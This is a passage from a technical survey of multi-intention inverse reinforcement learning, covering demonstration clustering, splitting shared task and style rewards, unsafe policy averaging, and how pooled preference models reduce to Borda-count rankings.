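P(start a new group) = α / (M − 1 + α)

The number α controls how likely a demonstration is to start a new group. Suppose ten demonstrations are already sorted, seven into Group 1 and three into Group 2, and α = 1. The eleventh joins Group 1 with probability 7/11 (64%), joins Group 2 with probability 3/11 (27%) and starts a new group with probability 1/11 (9%).

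The demonstrated behaviour then changes these odds. Suppose the demonstration has probability 0.001 under Group 1's reward, 0.002 under Group 2's and 0.02 under a candidate reward for the new group. Multiplying by 7, 3 and 1 gives 0.007, 0.006 and 0.02, so the new group has a 61% chance. In one version of their method, Bighashdel and colleagues draw the group at random from these probabilities, delete any empty groups, update the rewards and move on to the next demonstration.

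This removes the need to fix K, but the choice of α still builds in an assumption about the number of groups. In a test with three true rewards and 48 demonstrations, values of α between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Lower values produced fewer groups, higher values produced more, and both led to worse imitation. On its own, the restaurant rule produces an average of 2.9 groups from 48 demonstrations when α = 0.5, and 4.5 when α = 1, so the best values were those that already assumed roughly the right number. When the number of objectives is unknown, it is worth trying several values of α to check whether the groups stay the same.

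### Good fits with bad groups

Even with the right K, EM can converge to a poor answer. In the cup example, if both groups start with the same value of d and equal shares, every trip has a membership of 0.5 in each. Both refits then give the pooled answer of 65% close passes, and later rounds cannot separate the groups. Random starting values avoid this problem, but EM can still converge to other poor answers.

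Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) measured how serious this is in *LiMIIRL*. They built random grid worlds with lanes of three materials, such as water, dirt and grass, and three kinds of traveller, each preferring one material. They ran 100 repetitions with 100 training demonstrations each. The table compares random starts with their warm start and with a learner that knew the true groups. Lower values are better throughout.

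| | Rounds of EM | Misfit to new demonstrations | Grouping error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Warm start | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True groups known | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The random starts recovered much worse rewards, although the misfit barely differs and the confidence intervals overlap. A common remedy for poor starts is to run EM several times and keep the run with the highest likelihood. These results suggest that choosing by likelihood is unreliable here, because solutions that fit about equally well can contain quite different objectives.

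The warm start adds up the features along each demonstration, groups the totals with a standard clustering algorithm such as k-means, and fits one reward to each cluster. EM then starts from those rewards and can still move demonstrations between clusters.

Snoswell and colleagues prove that a version of this start is close to a stable EM solution if the groups are far enough apart. The main condition concerns typical demonstrations. If τ and τ′ are typical of one group and τ″ comes from another, then for some positive margin m:

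Φ(τ)·Φ(τ′) − Φ(τ)·Φ(τ″) ≥ m

A typical demonstration must resemble its own group's feature totals more than any other group's. For the cup robot, routes A and B, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a margin of 1. Route C has features (0.7, 0.7), so its margin with A is only 0.28. The theorem still holds with a minority of atypical demonstrations and some clustering mistakes, and its guarantee improves quickly as m grows.

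Real data may not meet the condition. Snoswell and colleagues also fitted three groups to GPS records of taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments. Fitting a reward to each initial cluster cut training by about 130 minutes compared with a random start, but the final fit was no better. A version that needs less computation, which uses each cluster's average features as its starting weights, took longer than a random start. The researchers attribute this to substantial overlap between the groups. Between 85% and 90% of the drivers seemed to prefer roads with higher speed limits, and the remaining rewards differed in preferred districts and road types. Nobody knows the drivers' true objectives, so these groups are only a plausible description of the trips.

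### Demonstrations that overlap

People with different aims often do the same thing for a while. Three drivers heading for different exits share the road until the first exit, and their driving on that stretch doesn't reveal where each is going. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) showed that this overlap can make a popular family of methods perform worse.

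These methods build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a neural network to distinguish demonstrated actions from the robot's own and rewards the robot when the network classifies its actions as demonstrated. To learn several objectives, InfoGAIL and IntentionGAIL add a bonus when an action reveals which objective the robot is pursuing. On a stretch of road shared by several objectives, the right action is the same for each, so it doesn't reveal which one the robot is pursuing. The robot therefore loses reward for imitating perfectly, and the loss is proportional to log n when n objectives share the action.

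EM avoids this penalty. Bighashdel and colleagues trained a separate output for each objective to judge whether an action looks demonstrated, and used a further network to estimate memberships. An action that suits three objectives can then earn full reward under all of them. The simulated tests included a robot arm that reached for one of several coloured balls. The researchers scored how often each method assigned a demonstrated state and action to the right objective:

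| Task | InfoGAIL / IntentionGAIL | EM version |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, two balls | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Arm, three balls | 72.0% | 97.1% |
| Arm, four balls | 52.4% | 96.8% |
| Hopping robot, two objectives | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Running robot, three objectives | 79.5% | 96.5% |

The two approaches perform almost equally well when the objectives are easy to separate, but the gap between them widens as the objectives overlap more. Both require the number of objectives as an input. The demonstrations came from trained policies with exact objectives, so the test isolates the effect of overlap and provides little evidence about human error.

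### Learning without a model of the environment

The original EM method has another practical drawback. To calculate how probable a demonstration is under a candidate reward, it must compute how someone with that reward would behave. This computation is repeated in every round, and it requires either a model of how the world responds to each action or a lot of trial and error, which can be dangerous when the robot is a car or carries hot coffee.

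*Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that needs only the recorded data. It first fits a policy to each person's demonstrations by behavioural cloning. If that policy is the best one for the person's reward, no small change to it should increase the reward. The method therefore estimates how each small change would affect the feature totals and looks for feature weights under which the effects cancel out. It also allows for the error in these estimates, which is larger for people who gave few demonstrations. EM then groups people whose data fit the same weights.

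A policy that minimizes the reward would pass the same test, since small changes to it have no first-order effect either. The method requires all weights to be positive, to guard against simply reversing the reward. This works if the designers already know whether each feature is good or bad, which is the kind of outside assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable.

One experiment reused the puddle grid. Some of the simulated agents ignored the puddles, and others avoided them by going around the top, around the bottom, or either way at random. All the avoiders had the same reward. The method grouped the agents more accurately than Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method did, and it took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, compared with 61 to 93. Grouping also improved the recovered rewards. The method could not recover the right weights from only the agent that always went around the top, but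 it could when it combined that agent's demonstrations with those of the agent that went around the bottom.

Ramponi and colleagues also tried the method on 14 Twitter accounts, with retweeting as the action. One of the three groups strongly favoured popular posts, and its four members were a bot, a company and two human resources managers. The method had not used this information, so the match is some evidence that the group is meaningful, though four accounts are very few. The method must be given the number of groups and who produced each demonstration.

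### Clustering behaviour before inferring rewards

All these methods ultimately sort demonstrations by which reward explains them best, since even with the warm start, EM determines the final assignments. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead sort demonstrations by how they look and infer rewards only afterwards. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to trace, because someone can inspect the clusters before any reward learning begins.

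A neural network summarises each demonstration as a list of numbers. Training passes each demonstration through the network twice, with different random parts of the network switched off each time. It makes the two resulting summaries more similar to each other and less similar to those of other demonstrations. Training also does this with short segments of each demonstration. The method then links each demonstration to its nearest neighbours and looks for tightly connected groups, without needing the number of groups in advance. Finally, it runs single-objective IRL on each group.

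The researchers tested this on five simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations from each trained expert policy. Two tasks had six built-in modes of behaviour and three had three. The main rival, Ess-InfoGAIL, needs a fixed number of groups and a few labelled demonstrations. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the groups match the built-in modes. Both rivals had the right number of groups:

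| Task | Behaviour first | Ess-InfoGAIL | K-means on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Pushing arm | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Walking robot | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Hopping robot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Running robot | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Ess-InfoGAIL's score for the pushing arm fell to 0.74 with three groups and 0.62 with twelve, both the wrong number. Not having to guess the number of groups is therefore an advantage. The neural network matters less on the easy tasks, where k-means does just as well when given the right number.

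The reaching-arm task had six targets, but the method found 12 clusters. It split the demonstrations for each target in two, according to which way the elbow bent. Mone and colleagues count this as a success because it lets a user choose the elbow position. Ess-InfoGAIL learned one policy per target, so it did not offer that choice.

But the true reward depended only on how close the fingertip came to the target. The method had split one objective into two, each of which penalised the other elbow position. On a measure where 0 means a learned reward matches the true one, the separate rewards scored 0.71, worse than Ess-InfoGAIL's 0.62. Taking the higher reward in each pair lowered the score to 0.54, better than any competing method. This fix requires knowing which clusters share a target. The researchers knew because they had built the task, but a robot in a home would have to work it out.

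Ramponi and colleagues' puddle avoiders show the same risk. Some go around the top and others around the bottom, so a method that sorts by behaviour first would probably separate them, even though pooling them made their reward recoverable. The summaries also reflect any regular difference in movement, including one caused by inexperience or a different joystick.

Mone and colleagues' method can add new behaviour more easily than Ess-InfoGAIL, which has to be retrained from scratch. To test this, they held back some of the modes, then updated the network and trained rewards only for the new clusters. This worked, though the method ended up with four or five clusters on the tasks that had three modes. They expect more difficulty when some modes are much rarer than others, and have not yet tested the method on human demonstrations.

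### Objectives that switch partway through

So far, we have assumed that each demonstration has a single objective. But a person guiding the cup robot might hurry across an empty room and then slow down near someone's laptop, so sorting the whole trip into one group would misrepresent part of it.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) introduces PRISM, which assigns a probability to each objective at every step. Some earlier models assumed that the next objective depends only on the current one. PRISM uses a small recurrent neural network to carry information forward from earlier steps, so those steps can also affect when the objective changes. Finding the reward for each objective is then a separate problem with an exact solution. In tests on a grid world, mice in a labyrinth and a large set of robot manipulation recordings, PRISM predicted held-out behaviour better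 than the methods it was compared with. PRISM needs the complete recording before it can divide it by objective, so in this form it can't detect that a robot's user has just changed their mind.

Similar ideas have helped with human data outside robotics. The dissertation *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) uses EM to group students by the rewards behind their choices in a probability tutoring program. A later version, which let the reward change within a session, outperformed methods with fixed rewards on data from the tutor and three clinical datasets. Despite the better predictions, a switch between fitted rewards might reflect tiredness or something the recording left out instead of a change in objective.

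### What a cluster stands for

Two people with different objectives can behave identically. If the fastest route for the cup robot is also the one furthest from the seated person, Groups 1 and 2 will both take it, and no algorithm can tell the two groups apart without demonstrations from a different layout.

A split between groups can also reflect a difference in skill. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fix β at 0.5 for everyone, so their method can represent a careless group only by giving it smaller weights in the same proportions.

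A cluster can also describe a kind of trip rather than a type of person. In the highway experiment, one human subject produced all four driving styles. The repeated-answer test can check which it describes, using clusters in place of answers. If one person's demonstrations share a cluster much more often than different people's do, across different days and tasks, the robot has reason to remember a user's cluster. Otherwise, it would do better to find out what the user wants on each trip.

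## Separating the shared task from personal style

Methods that sort demonstrations usually fit a separate reward to each group and treat the groups as unrelated, so they can't use one group's demonstrations to learn what the other groups also want. Users of the cup robot differ over speed and distance, but they all want the coffee delivered without spills. If 60 demonstrations fall into three equal groups, these methods learn that shared goal separately for each group from only 20 demonstrations, although all 60 contain evidence about it.

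Small groups also make it harder to tell what a person is trying to do from how they do it. Suppose people show a robot how to balance a pole on a moving cart, and one of them always lets the pole lean slightly left. From that person's data alone, the aim could be to keep the pole up or to make it lean. Data from someone whose pole leans right would help, since both people keep it up, but a clustering algorithm is likely to put them in different groups.

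Chen and colleagues, who cited the airline pilots as a case of extreme variety, tackled both problems in the same 2020 paper. Their method, Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD), writes each group's reward as a sum:

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ

R₀ is the task reward, which everyone shares. Sᵢ is the style reward of group i, and αᵢ is the weight on style, chosen in advance. The method learns R₀ from all the demonstrations and Sᵢ only from group i's. For the cup robot, R₀ would cover delivering the coffee without spilling it, and the style rewards would cover speed and distance. The method assumes that people put completing the task ahead of their own style, so every demonstration should score nearly as well as possible on R₀.

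### The adversarial fit and the penalty

MSRD builds on adversarial IRL, a relative of GAIL that constructs its classifier from a reward function, so training the classifier also produces a reward. If f is the reward and π is the robot's current policy, the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the demonstrator is:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / [exp(f(s,a)) + π(a | s)]

Training alternates between the reward and the policy. It adjusts f to raise D on demonstrated steps and lower it on the robot's steps, then adjusts π to earn more reward, with a bonus for varied actions. Suppose exp(f) is 0.6 for an action the robot takes with probability 0.2. D is then 0.75, so the classifier labels the action as the demonstrator's. Training makes the robot take the action more often, and if its probability reaches 0.6, D falls to 0.5, which favors neither the demonstrator nor the robot.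 If the same happens for every action, π equals exp(f), so an action's probability grows exponentially with f, as in the standard model of human choice.

MSRD replaces f with Rᵢ and trains one policy for each style. It also subtracts a penalty, αᵢ times the average size of Sᵢ, from the objective that the reward networks maximise.

Without the penalty, the fit could not separate the shared task from personal style, just as Beliaev and Pedarsani's model cannot separate the true reward from personal errors. Suppose that three styles all need an extra reward of 1 for keeping the cup upright, and every αᵢ is 1. If R₀ includes this reward, the style rewards can stay at 0 and there is no penalty, but if each style reward includes it separately, the penalties add up to 3. Both versions lead to the same behaviour, but the first scores better. The penalty therefore moves whatever all the styles need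 into R₀ and leaves only the differences in the style rewards.

### Simulated styles and assigned strokes

Chen and colleagues tested this on the pole and on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They scored new trajectories of varying quality with the learned task reward and measured its correlation with the true one, which was staying upright for the pole and forward speed for the hopper:

| Task | MSRD's task reward | Ordinary adversarial IRL |
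|---|---|---|
| Pole, 20 styles | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Hopper, 2 styles | 0.943 | 0.89 |

Ordinary adversarial IRL fitted some styles too closely and mixed their quirks into its estimate of the task. MSRD also recovered the styles better than adversarial IRL trained on each one separately. On the pole task, the average correlation with the true style rewards was 0.78 for MSRD and 0.64 for adversarial IRL.

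The demonstrations came from policies trained on the task reward plus a bonus for behaving differently from one another, so their rewards already had the additive form that MSRD assumes. The results show that MSRD can separate the two parts when rewards have this form, but they don't show that people's preferences have it.

The researchers also recruited ten students to guide a real robot arm through table tennis strokes. After watching a video of each stroke and practising it, each student demonstrated push, slice and topspin strokes, both forehand and backhand, three times each. The researchers kept only recordings in which the ball went back over the net and the movement closely resembled the assigned stroke. They gave MSRD the stroke labels. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. The learned task reward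 averaged 1.48 for the successful demonstrations and 1.28 for copies altered to look like misses.

The researchers assigned the strokes, such as topspin, and each person demonstrated every style, so the experiment tests separating strategies more than separating preferences. Discarding failed and atypical strokes also removed much of the variation in skill that would complicate the problem in a home.

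### Explaining a new person as a mixture

MSRD needs all the demonstrations at the start, each labelled by style. A household robot would meet its users one at a time, without labels. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, adapted the split to this situation. Their method, FLAIR, keeps a library of policies and first tries to explain each new demonstration as a mixture of them. At every step, the mixture averages the actions that the library's policies would take:

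a = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_M a_M

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. FLAIR tries random sets of weights, up to 2,000 in the pole task. For each set, it runs the mixture and compares the states the robot visits with those in the demonstration, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the best mixture's divergence is below a threshold ε, FLAIR stores its weights. Otherwise, it trains a new policy on the demonstration with adversarial IRL and keeps either the mixture or the new policy, whichever is closer to the demonstration. If it keeps the new policy, it also adds it to the library.

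A low threshold ε leads to more training and a larger library, while a high one allows poor imitations. The researchers set it to 1 for the pole, 40 for a simulated lunar lander and 8 for a simulated walking robot. For the pole, they chose the value by watching videos of the mixtures and judging how closely they matched the demonstrations. A home robot has no obvious way to set ε for a new task by itself.

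FLAIR also updates the shared task reward and the style rewards as demonstrations arrive. To keep the styles distinct, it adds a loss based on the mixture weights. If ξⱼ is the demonstration that founded style j, and ξᵢ is another demonstration with weight wᵢⱼ on that style, the loss is:

[exp(Sⱼ(ξᵢ)) − wᵢⱼ exp(Sⱼ(ξⱼ))]²

Here Sⱼ(ξ) is the total style reward along the trajectory. A stroke that is 30% topspin should score about 1.2 less on the topspin reward than the founding topspin stroke, because exp(−1.2) is about 0.3. A stroke with no topspin should score as low as possible. The paper's proof assumes that a demonstration with weight 0.3 on a style is 0.3 times as probable under that style's reward, which isn't generally true of averaged actions. The loss still helped in practice. In the pole task, the style rewards did not distinguish between the styles without it.

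With ten demonstrations per task, finding a mixture took about 77% fewer practice episodes than training a policy of the same quality with adversarial IRL. The researchers then gave FLAIR 100 demonstrations one after another, and the library grew to 17 policies for the pole, 10 for the lander and 6 for the walker. They had made these demonstrations from five policies and 95 random mixtures of them, so five policies could have been enough, and FLAIR was well suited to represent the other 95 demonstrations. People whose behaviour isn't a mixture of earlier users' behaviour could make the library grow much faster.

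### Twenty-eight people and their preferred strokes

FLAIR's table tennis study comes closer to testing what people want. One person demonstrated a push, a slice, a topspin and a lob, and the researchers trained a policy on each. Another 28 people then learned and practised the four strokes, and each demonstrated their preferred stroke five times. The researchers prepared 20 mixtures of the four policies and found the closest and least close match for each participant. For comparison, they trained a policy from scratch on each participant's demonstrations, limited to 20 practice episodes.

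The participants came back to watch the robot play four times with each of their three policies, in random order. After every stroke, they answered four questions about the task and six about whether the robot had matched their style:

| Policy | Task score (16–80) | Style score (24–120) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest mixture | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Least close mixture | 59.5 | 70.3 |
| Learned from scratch | 56.6 | 90.0 |

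The closest mixture scored much higher on style than the least close one, which shows that the matching works and that people notice when it fails. The advantage over learning from scratch is less clear. On style, it was 0.3 of a point per question on a five-point scale. The reported p-value of 0.032 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. On the task, even the least close mixture scored slightly higher than learning from scratch, so much of the benefit probably comes from reusing policies that already play well. Several participants called the policies learned from scratch "jerky" or "noisy", and a larger training budget might have narrowed the gap.

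### Two safe actions with an unsafe average

Averaging works for table tennis because a stroke between a topspin and a lob is still a stroke. It can fail when there is an obstacle. Suppose a laptop stands between the cup robot and the table, and one policy passes it on the left and another on the right, both safely. If the two policies are averaged with equal weights, their sideways movements cancel and the arm carries the coffee straight into the laptop. The set of safe actions is not convex, meaning that an action between two safe ones may be unsafe.

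Researchers know this problem from shared control, in which a robot averages its own command with a person's. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) argues that averaging can turn two safe inputs into a collision even when nothing in the scene moves, and that it can be very hard to predict when this will happen. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes a search for failures in simulated scenes that found collisions even when the simulated human was nearly optimal, because the two inputs sometimes pointed to opposite sides of an obstacle. However, *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) acknowledges that averaging can be the best solution when the two paths lie close together.

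FLAIR has some protection against this. It runs each mixture before accepting it, and should reject one that hits the laptop because the motion would look very unlike the demonstration. But the check covers only the scene it was run in, so the stored weights may no longer be safe if someone later moves the laptop. The robot could instead pick one policy at random for the whole trip, using the weights as probabilities. Each trip would then be as safe as the policy it uses, though the robot could no longer produce behavior between those of the individual policies.

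Another remedy is to check the action after averaging. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that converts the averaged command into joint movements while keeping the arm a minimum distance from obstacles. In simulation and in a virtual-reality study with ten participants, this reduced the time the arm spent too close to obstacles without hurting performance. The protection is approximate because the solver works in discrete steps and satisfies the distance rule only up to a numerical tolerance. Such a filter also can't determine which side of the laptop the user would prefer.

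### Imperfect demonstrators and Mars rover planners

MSRD depends heavily on its assumption that everyone does the task nearly perfectly. *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) tested MSRD on demonstrations from partly trained policies. The correlation between MSRD's task reward and the true one was 0.55 for the hopper, 0.71 for a simulated running robot and −0.30 for a double pendulum. The pendulum result varied too much between runs for its sign to mean much.

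The paper's own method, REPRESENT, keeps the split between shared and style rewards but first estimates what better and worse performance look like. It learns a rough policy and reward for each style, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the policy, and fits a smooth curve to the reward as it falls. It then fits the shared and style rewards to these curves, with a penalty like MSRD's and a loss like FLAIR's. The learned task rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.95, 0.93 and 0.999, and the robots often performed much better than the demonstrations. For example, the running robot earned a reward of about 3,900 in each style, against roughly 1,200 for the demonstrators.

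These tests were all in simulation, with known style labels and mostly only two styles. Only one task used human demonstrations, which the experimenters provided. The task was to move a kettle by pushing its body or holding its handle. REPRESENT barely improved on the demonstrations when it followed either style, scoring −121.9 against their −122.9 for one and −169.2 against their −174.5 for the other. Following the task reward alone gave −106.5. Keeping to a person's style can therefore make the robot worse at the task, which may be worthwhile if the person cares enough about the style.

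Jayanthi, Chen and colleagues, in *DROID* (2023), used demonstrations that nobody had staged: routes that 37 planners at NASA had designed for the Curiosity rover over 154 Martian days. The researchers treated each planner as a separate style, although each had designed routes for only two to five days in the training data. DROID splits the policy as well as the reward into shared and personal parts. The table shows how far from the goal the planned routes ended on days kept back for testing:

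| What the planners share | Average distance from the goal |
|---|---|
| Everything (one pooled model) | 3.88 |
| Nothing (a separate model each) | 5.95 |
| Part of the reward | 7.46 |
| Part of the reward and part of the policy (DROID) | 0.28 |

Splitting only the reward, as MSRD does, worked worse than either pooling all the planners' data or modelling each planner separately, probably because each planner's policy still had to be learned from a few days of data. DROID also improves the fit in other ways, but removing only its policy split made it generalise less well.

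DROID's advantage is mainly on the shared task. On the test days, the separate models predicted the planners' own choices slightly better than DROID did. The planners' styles may also have differed little. Only seven of the 666 possible pairs of planners differed significantly in a statistical test, five of those pairs included the same person, and some of the variation came from the terrain. With so few routes per planner, though, the test could easily have missed real differences.

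### Shutting a door or leaving it open

All these methods assume that people want the same task and differ only in how they want it done. Suppose three people teach a robot what to do with a bedroom door. Ana wants it shut gently, Ben wants it shut and doesn't mind the noise, and Carla wants it left open so she can hear the baby. Ana and Ben differ in style, but Carla wants a different result.

Suppose a closed door has a reward of 1 for Ana, 1 for Ben and −1 for Carla. MSRD's penalty adds up the sizes of the αᵢSᵢ terms, which are the gaps between each person's reward and R₀. If the three policies visit the closed-door state equally often, the total is smallest when R₀ is the median, which is 1. "Shut the door" then becomes the shared task, and Carla's style reward has to contribute −2 to bring her reward back to −1. If only Ana and Carla had taught the robot, any R₀ between −1 and 1 would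 give the same total, so the supposed shared task would be arbitrary.

The sum can still represent Carla's wishes, because R₀ and her style reward add up to −1, but using R₀ by itself causes problems. A robot that follows the task reward for each new user will shut the door even when that user, like Carla, wants it open, and a developer who measures success by R₀ will count her open door as a failure. A stronger penalty also makes her wishes harder to represent. FLAIR could make the result worse by averaging the two policies, which would leave the door half shut.

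Researchers can catch the problem by looking for a style reward that reverses the task reward for a finished result, or by showing people each other's results and asking whether the job is done. Ana may dislike how Ben shut the door but will agree it is shut, while Carla will say the robot has done the wrong thing.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, simulate several users correcting one robot, including a user like Carla. The robot carries an object through one of two gaps in a wall and puts it down in a target zone. Three users disagree about which gap the robot should use, exactly where it should put the object and how fast it should move. A fourth, user H, wants the object just outside the zone, so a robot that obeys H fails the task, although whether H is wrong depends on who gets to define the zone.

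In the simulation, H also continued to influence the shared policy after leaving. The robot kept learning from users who all preferred the other gap, and H's habit shrank to 15% of its original size but then stayed there because H's old corrections were still in the training data. Deleting those corrections reduced the habit to 2%. Pathak and Krishna describe one alternative, which is to freeze the shared policy and give each user a small add-on network trained only on their own corrections. H then can't affect anyone else, but the shared policy also can't learn from what the other three users agree on.

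### Sharing less than a whole task

Neither Ana nor Carla wants the robot to trap a child's fingers in the door. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) looks for such shared prohibitions instead of a shared task. Its method, MOCI, uses EM to group unlabelled demonstrations and fit a reward to each group. It then marks an unvisited state as forbidden if doing so makes the demonstrations of all the groups together sufficiently more probable. An unvisited state on an otherwise attractive route is much stronger evidence of a prohibition than one in a remote corner.

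The researchers tested MOCI on small grids where some simulated travellers preferred grass, others preferred rocks, and none could enter water. MOCI recovered the water squares and both preferences from 20 demonstrations, but it also marked some harmless squares as forbidden because nobody had gone there. Grouping the travellers made little difference to how accurately MOCI identified the prohibitions. On a combined accuracy score from 0 to 1, it scored 0.91 with two groups and 0.89 with one. MOCI can also miss a prohibition if a single clumsy demonstrator enters a forbidden square, because it only looks for prohibitions among unvisited states.

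People share even less in Kim and colleagues' exoskeleton method. It first trains a neural network on everyone's recorded movements to predict how the next state will differ from the current one, which requires no ratings. It then freezes this network and trains a separate reward on top of it for each group of users, using the ratings. The groups share a description of movement but no goal, so a user like Carla doesn't need to cancel anyone else's task. But the method has to relearn even the wishes everyone shares from each group's own ratings.

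## Learning from raters who disagree

Large sets of ratings often come from anonymous crowds, and the usual method fits a single reward model to all the answers. If raters split evenly between two options, the model gives both the same reward, but an uneven split is harder to notice because the model ranks one option above the other, as it would if they all agreed.

### Which option a pooled model ranks first

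Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks the options by **Borda count**, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any score.

The reason is fairly simple. Apart from a small correction that keeps the rewards finite, the best fit makes each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

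Σ_b P(model predicts a beats b) = Σ_b (share of raters who prefer a to b)

An option with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so the order of the rewards has to follow the order of the wins.

In the cup example, suppose that raters always answer according to their preferences. Group 1 ranks the routes A, C, B, and Group 2 ranks them B, C, A. Each row below shows the share of raters who prefer that route to each of the others:

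| Route | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum of shares | Average value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast and close | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| B: slow and distant | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C: in between | 0.4 | 0.6 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The fitted rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. A robot that maximises this reward always takes route A, even though A is worth nothing to 40% of users and C has a higher average value than A.

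A better algorithm could not fix this using the same data. If route C were worth 0.3 to everyone instead of 0.7, every rater would give the same answers, but A would have the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no fixed rule for turning comparisons into scores recovers the order of average values in every case. The pooled ranking matches the averages if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and a mild technical condition holds. In the cup example the distributions differ, since people disagree a great deal about the value of A and not at all about the value of C.

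The winner also depends on which clips the designers include. Suppose they add a route D that scores 0.5 on both speed and distance. Every rater prefers C to D, so C gains 1.0, while A gains only 0.6. The sums are now 2.0 for C and 1.8 for A, so the robot switches from A to the compromise, C, even though no rater's wishes have changed and none of them wants D.

Raters can exploit the rule too. If everyone in Group 2 pretends to prefer C to B, C's sum in the original three-route comparison rises to 1.4 and C beats A. Group 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive is a familiar weakness of Borda count. People who share a robot at home might misreport their preferences in this way, though paid strangers have little reason to.

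### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect such disagreement. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a distribution of scores for each option instead of one score. In the simpler of two versions, the distribution is normal, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

P(a preferred to b) = F( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters prefer the option with the higher mean. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts only 64%. An option that wins and loses unpredictably against many others therefore gets a large σ. The second version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

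In a simulated test, the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number, and a hidden coin flip made the rest worth either twice their number or zero. The method predicted a wide spread of values for the options affected by the coin, while an ordinary reward model followed the Borda count and got the average values wrong.

A single number, r², summarises a whole dataset:

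r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average variance within options)

An r² near 1 means that the options themselves explain most of the variation in scores, and a low r² means that something hidden matters. The researchers tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers, where half the raters' choices were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. The simpler version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave the combined data the lowest r², but 0.53 was the result for mixed data in one version and for harmlessness data alone in the other. r² can therefore be used to compare datasets under one version of the method, but there is no general threshold that indicates disagreement.

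A robot could use the predicted spread to avoid contentious behaviour by choosing the option with the highest low-end score. For the cup, that would be route C. On prompts in the chatbot data designed to trick the chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Scoring answers by the bottom 1% of the second version's distribution reduced this to 13.4%, but accuracy at judging helpfulness also fell, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

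A wide spread does not show what caused it. The method counts both careless answers and real differences as hidden context, so researchers still need something like the repeated-answer test to tell them apart. The formula also treats the scores of a and b as independent, so it can't represent that the people who like route A are the ones who dislike route B. The method can show designers that a single reward won't suit everyone, but it can't identify which route a particular user wants.

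### Why anonymous comparisons can hide the groups

Serving those users requires finding the groups, and anonymous comparisons may not contain enough information to do so. Here are two populations of perfectly consistent raters:

| Population | Rankings, best to worst |
|---|---|
| First | 60% A, C, B; 40% B, C, A |
| Second | 20% each: A, C, B; A, B, C; C, A, B; C, B, A; B, A, C |

In both populations, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 60% prefer C to B. If each person answers one question anonymously, the data can't distinguish the two populations, however many people take part. Yet 40% of the first population ranks the options B, C, A, and nobody in the second does. A robot that based its family of objectives on the wrong population would include preferences that nobody holds. Designers could rule out the second population by assuming exactly two groups, but the comparisons do not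 support that assumption over the alternative.

Assuming two groups isn't always enough once raters make errors. If half the raters follow a Bradley-Terry model and the other half follow the same model with the rewards reversed, the errors in one half balance those in the other. Every pair then splits 50–50, however strong the raters' preferences are.

But such cases are rare. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that anonymous pairs generically identify two Bradley-Terry groups if there are at least five items. "Generically" means that unlimited data would determine both groups' rewards and their shares except in special cases, such as the perfectly opposed halves, which parameters drawn at random would have zero probability of hitting.

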